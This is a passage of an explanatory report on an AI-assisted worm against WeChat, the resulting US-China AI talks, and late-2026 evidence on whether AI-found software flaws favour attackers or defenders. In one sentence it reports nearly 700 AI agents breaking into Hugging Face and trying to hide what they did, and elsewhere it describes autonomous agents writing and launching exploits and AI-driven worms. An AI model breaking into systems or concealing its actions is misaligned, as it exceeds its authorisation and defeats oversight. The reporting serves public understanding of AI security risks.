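The fourth was more research, including on chips and basic software, to reduce China's reliance on foreign technology. Chen also wanted shared pools of data and faster work on a national network of computing centres. China Daily reports that he called for specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight, apparently the fifth item. The last two were new ways of informing and mobilising the public, and deeper international cooperation.

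Chen meant something different by cooperation than Calif did. Calif had presented its work with Tencent as an example for the United States and China. Chen called AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries catch up, and opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers". His remarks read more like an argument against American export controls than an offer to share information about software flaws.

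### Other reactions in China

The most direct Chinese reaction to the worm came from an academic. On 11 September, The New York Times published an analysis by Kuo and Wu, *For China, a mock AI attack on WeChat signals a dangerous new era*, which said the discovery had "rattled experts and Chinese analysts" and described WeChat as practically part of China's national infrastructure.

One of those analysts was Zhao Minghao, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai. He called the ability to disrupt a digital platform of this size "a new type of nuclear weapon", according to *في غضون ساعات فقط.. الصين تواجه تهديدًا خطيرًا وقاتلًا*, i24NEWS's Arabic summary of the Times article. The quotation has been translated at least once, so its wording may not be exact.

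The comparison to a nuclear weapon conveys how important WeChat is to China, but it overstates what Calif demonstrated. WeWorm took over individual accounts but did not disable the platform, and Tencent could block it with a change on its own servers. The comparison works better as a warning that Chinese leaders could mistake an outbreak for an attack by a foreign government.

i24NEWS also expects Chinese regulators to look more closely at Tencent, but it does not name a regulator or describe any action.

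Chinese officials said a good deal about AI that month, but the statements that drew the most attention abroad were about other disputes. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, appears in i24NEWS's story about the worm, but the accusations she rejected as a distortion of the facts were about other Chinese uses of AI, such as building surveillance systems aimed at foreign governments and Uyghurs in Syria.

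In mid-September a foreign ministry spokesperson also accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The Los Angeles Times presents this as a response to the American debate about AI safety, which an AI researcher's warning had set off the week before.

The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, was responding to an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development. The newspaper said the essay contained many provisions for holding China back and amounted to a "Cold War script" for AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸官方稱 美加劇AI科技失衡*.

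#### The governance framework

National Cybersecurity Week opened in Jinan on 14 September, the day after Chen's article appeared, and the Cyberspace Administration published an updated framework for governing AI at the event. Martin reports that the framework focuses on autonomous agents and on AI in robots and other physical machines. It is guidance, not law, though China already requires AI services for the public to pass a government security review and register before launch.

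The framework identifies "loss of control" as a core risk, but Chen's six risks do not include it. Chinese officials evidently worry about runaway AI as well as foreign attacks, though their intelligence chief gave priority to the attacks. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, likewise says that AI agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among Beijing's concerns.

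At a forum during the week, Wang Jingtao, the regulator's deputy head, said that AI-driven attacks were becoming more automated and harder to notice and had become a key factor in national cybersecurity. Xinhua's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026) reports this alongside several companies' new products but does not mention WeWorm. One of those companies, NSFOCUS, sells an AI system that attacks customers' networks to find weaknesses before hackers do. Calif sells similar services in California, so the dual use that Chen complained about is an ordinary business in both countries.

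The article also describes guidelines that the regulator and two other government bodies issued in May. They cover the security of AI agents throughout their development and use, and propose sharing information about risks in the software and data that agents depend on. China had therefore begun responding to AI-driven hacking before Calif found the flaw.

### Before the summit

Washington and Beijing had been preparing to talk about AI since the spring. Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. According to Fei (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two sides would establish a protocol to keep "non-state actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. (Non-state actors are groups such as criminals and terrorists.)

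Reuters later reported that officials were planning the first official US-China talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, to be held in mid-September. The Indian Express carried the report as *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*. Unnamed sources said that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Washington also feared that China would develop a model as capable as Mythos. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

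The United States planned to raise cyberattacks in its AI talks with China before the public had heard of WeWorm. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) reported the plan on 7 September, the day before Calif published.

#### Calif's briefing of the White House

The American government could have known about the worm earlier, because Calif had briefed White House officials before publishing. i24NEWS writes that Calif hurried to tell both the White House and Tencent after building the tool, but Calif had in fact reported the flaw to Tencent before it had a working exploit. i24NEWS does not say when Calif briefed the White House or what it told the officials.

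The date of the White House briefing matters because Tencent did not block the attack for all users until late August. If Calif briefed the White House before then, American officials knew of an open flaw in an app that most of China uses. Thai Duong says his team spoke to security agencies before it finished the demonstration, so some officials may well have known that early. Nothing suggests that they misused the information, but Western critics' objection to China's two-day reporting rule would also apply to a briefing in early August.

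The briefing may also have influenced what the United States planned to discuss with China, but none of the reports on the agenda connects the two. American officials had many other reasons to worry about AI and hacking. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, and tried to hide what they had done.

#### Low expectations

On 17 September, a week before the summit, the Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all, and that senior officials doubted whether anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Trump had called growing concern about AI's dangers a "hoax". Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said a meeting on AI before the summit now seemed "entirely unlikely".

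Chen's article had reached Washington by then. One American official told the newspaper that the article accurately reflected the private views of Xi's government on the growing risks.

Experts disagreed about what the warning meant for the talks. Gao thought that Beijing saw AI safety as a contest and would not compromise on political security or control of its data to reach an international agreement. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, accepted that the Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI but doubted that this would lead the Party to seek a negotiated solution, particularly from a weaker position. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that China was becoming more willing to talk, partly because it seemed to be falling behind and partly because it was closely watching incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

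### What the two governments agreed

The meeting that Kennedy thought unlikely took place three days later, on the evening of Sunday 20 September, though it also covered trade. Bessent and the American trade official Jamieson Greer met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the talks, reports that the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said that the talks had been very successful and that the two sides had agreed to meet again.

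The Americans kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those controls were one of Chen's main complaints.

Two days before the summit, Fei urged the leaders to discuss worms specifically and to agree on limits to using adaptive ones, like the University of Toronto prototype, against civilian systems. Fei cited WeWorm, which was not adaptive, as evidence that AI is reducing the work needed to build such tools.

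He mainly argued that both countries are vulnerable. WannaCry affected about 18,000 internet addresses in China and also disrupted American hospitals. NotPetya, another worm from 2017, was aimed by Russia at Ukraine but spread to more than 60 countries, including Russia. Governments therefore have good reason to fear losing control of a worm, but this is a weaker reason to expect them to give up cyber weapons in general, since most hacking tools do not spread by themselves and a government can aim them more precisely.

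Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. The two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". They also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define "incident".

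| What the United States had proposed or wanted | What the White House announced |
|---|---|
| Talks on AI risks | A regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November |
| Mutual notification of AI incidents that threaten national security | A channel for incidents, without a definition of "incident" |
| Cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks | Nothing specific in Stan's account |
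| Self-policing and information sharing by AI companies | Nothing specific in Stan's account |

This was more than most observers had expected a week earlier, and it fits Chan's reading of Beijing better than Remler's. But it does not show Gao was wrong, because a dialogue and a channel do not require China to give up control over data or politics. They do not require much of the United States either. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that his government rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

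Neither Stan's account of the summit nor LB.ua's account of the New York talks mentions WeWorm. Officials may have discussed it in private, but there is no public evidence that either side raised it, and Fei's article shows only that a commentator thought they should.

The channel could still be useful if something like WeWorm escaped. It resembles the line of communication that AI policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk called for after Calif's announcement. If a worm from an American company were spreading through WeChat, officials in Washington could quickly tell Beijing that no government had launched it. This would work only if those officials knew about the worm and Beijing believed them. The White House knew about Calif's worm because the company chose to disclose it.

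The lack of a definition of "threat to national security" could also cause trouble. An escaped worm would surely qualify, but a serious flaw that a company has found and privately reported, as Calif did, probably would not. Neither government has much reason to disclose flaws that its intelligence services are keeping for their own use.

### The position in December 2026

It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. By December the two countries were again arguing in public about hacking, this time over attacks on the United States.

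The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably broken into several American government systems, including classified networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released in the summer to help organisations defend themselves. Dnews' *NYT: Χάκερ που συνδέονται με την Κίνα*, a Greek summary, says that American officials had become more confident of the link to China but that it was unclear how serious the breaches were.

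The Chinese embassy in Washington responded that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, and objected to using cybersecurity to smear the country. The embassy also called for international cooperation on rules for AI and the protection of cyberspace, according to *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA* by the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

If the American officials are right, state-linked hackers were using AI against the United States within months of Chen's complaint about what American models might do to China. The reports would also be a hard test for the new channel, which is much harder to use when one government accuses the other of a deliberate attack and the other denies it than when both want to contain an accident.

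## October to December 2026: whether attackers or defenders have gained

Calif concluded from WeWorm that AI makes such attacks possible for less skilled people and gives attentive defenders the advantage. WeWorm was a single case that never left Calif's test phones, so it could not settle either point. By December there was better evidence, including a large Google study of software flaws, two more serious finds involving Calif, and the first reports of criminals letting AI carry out part of an attack without human control.

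### Google's figures on flaws and attacks

The study, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, came out on 30 September 2026. It covers January 2025 to August 2026 and compares publicly disclosed flaws with those that Google saw attackers use. Google graded the flaws on its own risk scale instead of the usual ten-point one.

According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly additions to the CVE catalogue of disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. But it saw them exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

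That share offers little reassurance, because it was already tiny in 2025. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) indicates that the American flaw database recorded more than 45,000 entries in 2025, which would put that year's share at no more than about 0.28%. Attackers have therefore nearly kept pace with the growth in disclosures. Automatic numbering also inflates the total. ilsoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* notes that about 5,000 of the entries concern the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, and that Google saw no zero-day attacks using any of them.

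The figures for high-risk flaws are more worrying. In 2025, attackers used 28 flaws that Google rated high-risk. In the first eight months of 2026 they used 75, about four times as many per month.

Zero-days are the closest comparison with WeWorm because it used a flaw that Tencent did not know about. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used an average of eight zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, including 22 in August. Without August, the 2026 average would be between nine and ten, so much of the increase comes from that month. The August figure could be the start of a steep rise or a coincidence.

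Google thinks most of the growth in attacks came from flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers study patches and turn them into exploits. The rounded averages narrowly support this. Attackers used about seven more flaws a month in 2026 than in 2025, of which about four were already public and about three were zero-days.

### Why the public data undercount AI's finds

Google also found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others, and that far fewer of the AI-discovered flaws were low-risk. Researchers tend to point AI agents at important software, where a mistake matters more, so the difference does not necessarily mean that AI is better at finding serious flaws.

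Nobody knows how many flaws AI has found. CVE entries have no standard label for AI's involvement, so Google had to identify likely cases itself. Another reason, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), is that large cloud and online software companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own systems without requesting a CVE. Reporters could find no CVE for the WeChat flaw either.

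The gap may be very large. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found that only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had reported from Project Glasswing had become published CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Some findings may have been duplicates or false alarms, and others were probably still awaiting a patch.

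Much of the work missing from public data is probably by defenders, so the data may understate their gains. As an indication of the scale of defenders' work, one Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, 401 of which Google had found itself. A comparable update a year earlier fixed 11.

Attackers' discoveries are missing too, because nobody publishes a zero-day they intend to use. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gave ITPro two possible explanations for the small rise in zero-day attacks. AI might not yet be good enough to find important unknown flaws on a large scale, or governments and brokers might be finding many and keeping them secret. He thought the second less likely. But the first is hard to reconcile with Calif's finds. A simpler explanation is that AI can find such flaws, but the people using it best are mostly reporting them.

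VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 fit that explanation. The company attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as its rate for flaws in general. Its rates can't be compared with Google's, because VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months. Patrick Garrity, who did the research, concluded that frontier models were "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage" than to help attackers find flaws first.

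#### When a defender's find helps attackers

Even when defenders find a flaw first, users can still be attacked if they are slow to install the fix. Early in 2026 an AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software for remote access to company systems. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

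Two security companies found that attackers in general had become faster, though their figures differ so much that they must be measuring different things. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. An analyst at Recorded Future told The Business Times that attackers now needed 24 hours on average, down from 72.

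### The PHP flaws of October

PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers were preparing fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. Researchers at Calif, the security company Wiz and OpenAI had found the flaws and were working with the developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. Some later reports credit Calif alone with finding them.

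The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. Wiz says in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that proving they were exploitable took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and that frontier models made this much easier.

The developers planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, but word got out first:

- On 17 October Amazon's cloud division recorded an attempted attack on its decoy servers, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026). At least one outsider may therefore have known about a flaw before the leak.
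- On 20 October details began to circulate, and the developers warned users that a fix was coming.
- On 21 October the developers released the fixes a day early. Companies that distribute Linux had received them in advance.

For about a day, attackers knew that PHP had a serious flaw and most website owners had no fix to install. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes*, citing Reuters, says that government, health and education websites across Europe shut down temporarily to protect themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix at once. The leak therefore disrupted services even where nobody broke in.

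Reports differ on how much damage attackers did. IBTimes UK says the leak included a working exploit and that attacks followed within hours. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, saw hostile traffic, and the security company Patchstack said it had confirmed several cases of exploitation. Amazon described the flaws as "broadly exploited" on 21 October.

Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, a later Czech report, is more cautious. It says the exploits circulating before the fixes did not work, and that security companies had seen many attempts but no confirmed success. The first confirmed success was against decoy servers run by the researcher Adel Karimi. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, checked the evidence and agreed.

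The difference may largely be between attempted and successful attacks, which early reports of an emergency often fail to distinguish. Patchstack's statement is harder to explain this way, and victims do not always notice or report a break-in. Still, the public evidence suggests that most attackers did not have a reliable exploit on the day when it would have been most valuable.

Defenders therefore seem to have gained an early advantage, but many websites will stay exposed for much longer. IBTimes UK cites a scan that found about 884,000 servers running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that no longer receive normal support. The PHP developers published limited fixes for some of those versions and none for PHP 7.3 or earlier. If AI keeps finding old flaws in old software, it will also find many in programs that nobody maintains.

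### The Java flaw of November

On 17 November Calif announced a flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of the 500 largest American companies use. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use the flaw to run commands remotely on a company's servers. Calif researcher Quang Luong had found it with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a new model called GPT-6 Cyber.

Calif was more open about this work than it had been about WeWorm. It named the model, disclosed the cost, and published a technical analysis on the day of the announcement. According to ITPro's *Java4Shell*, Luong took an hour to find the flaw and two more to write the first working exploit, and the AI cost less than $200 in all.

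Outside verification was also stronger than for WeWorm. RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Cyber знайшла небезпечну вразливість Java*, which draws on The New York Times, says that journalists independently verified Calif's demonstration of the attack and found that it took less than an hour.

Comparing these three hours with the "about two days" that Calif gave for finding the WeChat flaw and writing the first exploit shows little about how fast AI improved between July and November. Java's source code is public, unlike WeChat's, and the Java exploit did not have to work on a phone. Calif has also not said how many other programs it searched without finding anything.

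#### How Calif coordinated the warning

The warning about the Java bug reached far more organisations than the one about WeChat. Volz and Freedman reported in *AI helps find major security bug in Java* that, in the days before the announcement, Calif worked with government agencies in all five countries of the Five Eyes alliance and with large companies including Google and Microsoft. Oracle, which owns the Java trademark, released its patch on the day Calif published.

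The American cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to install the patch immediately, in an alert that Canada's cyber security centre contributed to. South Korea's presidential office held an emergency meeting because the country depends on Java more than most, according to Hindustan Times' *US, South Korea issue urgent advisories*.

Calif released a small program that triggers the error but held back its exploits for particular products until users had had time to update. It said that each product needs its own exploit. Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026) reports that Thai Duong thought this would give administrators some time, but that he also expected unpatched systems to remain at risk for five to ten years. The Vanguard USA's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Java4Shell Java Flaw* (2026) says that nobody had reported an attack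 using the flaw by 17 November, though that is too early for the lack of reports to be very reassuring.

| | WeChat | PHP | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | 8 September | 20 October, after a leak | 17 November |
| First protection | By 28 August, on Tencent's servers | 21 October | 17 November |
| Who had to act | Tencent | Owners of websites that use PHP | Organisations running affected versions of Java |
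| Attacks reported | None | Many attempts, with a confirmed success on decoy servers | None by 17 November |

Unlike Tencent's server-side block, the fixes for PHP and Java only help those who install them. Calif argues that AI lets defenders find and fix flaws quickly. This is well supported for finding flaws and writing patches, but AI has done much less to speed up installing patches on millions of separate systems. That work is also growing. The Business Times reports that Oracle's July update contained 1,449 fixes, compared with 309 a year earlier.

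The defenders' advantage therefore seems real but uneven. Large software companies and their customers on centrally run services have probably gained the most. A small organisation with an old website and no security staff may well be worse off than before, because attackers can find out about its flaws more easily and it has no quicker way to repair them.

### Whether less skilled people can now do it

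The PHP and Java flaws do not show that beginners can do such work. Luong is a professional, and OpenAI had limited its 5 November release of GPT-6 Cyber to approved security clients. Mediasat reports that he chose which parts of Java the agent should examine, that most of its early findings were useless, and that the agent flagged the Java flaw after about 20 minutes of persistent prompting. Someone without his experience might have stopped sooner or failed to recognise the one important finding.

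Duong says that the best hacker is currently a "centaur", a person working with AI. He told The New York Times that he did not know how long this would last, perhaps three months or perhaps three years. His view is more cautious than Calif's September warning but broadly agrees with it.

#### A reporter's experiment

The best evidence about beginners comes from Otto (2026), a journalist who covers cybersecurity for the news site CyberScoop but has no coding experience. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* describes how he found a real flaw in six hours using two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on for WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and more than 40,000 sites had it installed. A security company confirmed his report within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE.

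Otto concludes that the barrier to discovering many kinds of flaw has disappeared. His experiment supports this for simple flaws in lightly examined software, the kind of target one of the models had advised him to look at. But an attacker using the flaw he found would have to trick a website's logged-in administrator, whereas WeWorm needed no action from the victim. Otto also did not build anything that spreads. His experiment is a single success, and he would have had less reason to publish a failure.

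#### What attackers are doing

Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from Google and the FBI. In September Google had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In mid-November Google reported that it had, for the first time, seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person in the loop.

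Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the main case, a system that studied new patches for popular web software, worked out what they fixed, and then wrote and launched attacks. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's findings support its earlier suspicion that AI was helping attackers use flaws that defenders had already fixed. They also mean that every patch gives attackers information, so installing patches slowly is becoming more dangerous.

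Unlike WeWorm, the system relied on flaws that were already public, and an up-to-date website would have been safe from them. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that most attackers were going after known, unfixed problems with greater speed and scale rather than using groundbreaking methods, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

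The FBI went further, warning in an alert of 13 November that Artex, the AI tool that hackers linked to China reportedly used against American government systems, let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. According to the alert, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), various attackers had used Artex since at least August against banks, governments, technology companies and others.

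This is the strongest official support for Calif's claim, but it describes what Artex makes possible and gives no figure for how many of its users were beginners. Google's list of those experimenting with such tools includes suspected Chinese espionage groups, which already have expertise. The tools also work best on simple weaknesses. Google says the tools currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that help defenders notice them.

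After the PHP flaws were fixed, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, many of them apparently written by AI, and they did not work. People with little skill can now produce something that looks like an exploit, but may not be able to tell that it fails. Defenders still had to spend time checking each one.

Google said in September that the cost of the best models and of computing power was one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid the cost by stealing access. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident response company, dealt with several break-ins in which attackers ran AI models on a victim's cloud account. In the worst cases, the bill reached $1 million before anyone stopped them.

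So far, AI has clearly made it easier for beginners to find simple flaws and attack unpatched systems. None of these cases shows a beginner finding an unknown flaw in a major app and using it to build a zero-click attack, but that may change soon. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which would mean between February and May 2027. Google has a commercial interest in this forecast because it sells AI tools for defence, but its September and November reports show how quickly the situation can change.

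### Worms built with AI and worms driven by AI

Coverage of "AI worms" in the autumn often failed to distinguish worms built with AI from worms that use AI as they spread. Calif built WeWorm with the help of AI, whereas the University of Toronto prototype uses AI to work out how to attack each new device.

Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, said in an AFP interview carried by The Standard in October that an AI-driven worm can look for whatever weakness a particular device has. A reused password or a badly configured database may be enough, even without a software flaw. A single fix, like the one Tencent used against WeWorm, would not stop a worm that adapts.

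Papernot also expects AI to change who becomes a target. A human attacker would rarely spend time on a coffee shop's computer or an old laptop in someone's basement, but an automated attack can target these machines and then use them to reach more valuable ones.

The interview followed a warning from Anthropic that AI-powered worms could soon spread across smart devices, such as household appliances. Papernot agreed that many of these devices have very poor security. Both were talking about AI-driven worms, so WeWorm is only indirect evidence for their concern. It shows that AI can help experts build a worm, but not that a model could keep one spreading among unfamiliar devices. The Toronto prototype is more relevant, although it too was a research project and not an attack.

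Google's November findings make the danger look somewhat closer, because some of the attack tools Google describes already change tactics depending on how a target responds. However, attackers direct these tools at victims, and the tools don't spread themselves as worms do. Papernot stressed that even a self-copying agent needs a person to launch it.

Papernot recommended keeping new models disconnected from the internet during early testing, setting up an international body to standardise how companies train and contain them, and making companies report security incidents. The first two measures would do little about models that anyone can already download, which is the kind his team used. Mandatory reporting could help sooner. He said that researchers currently learn only what AI developers choose to release, so they must spend time working out what a threat is before they can start on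 a defence.
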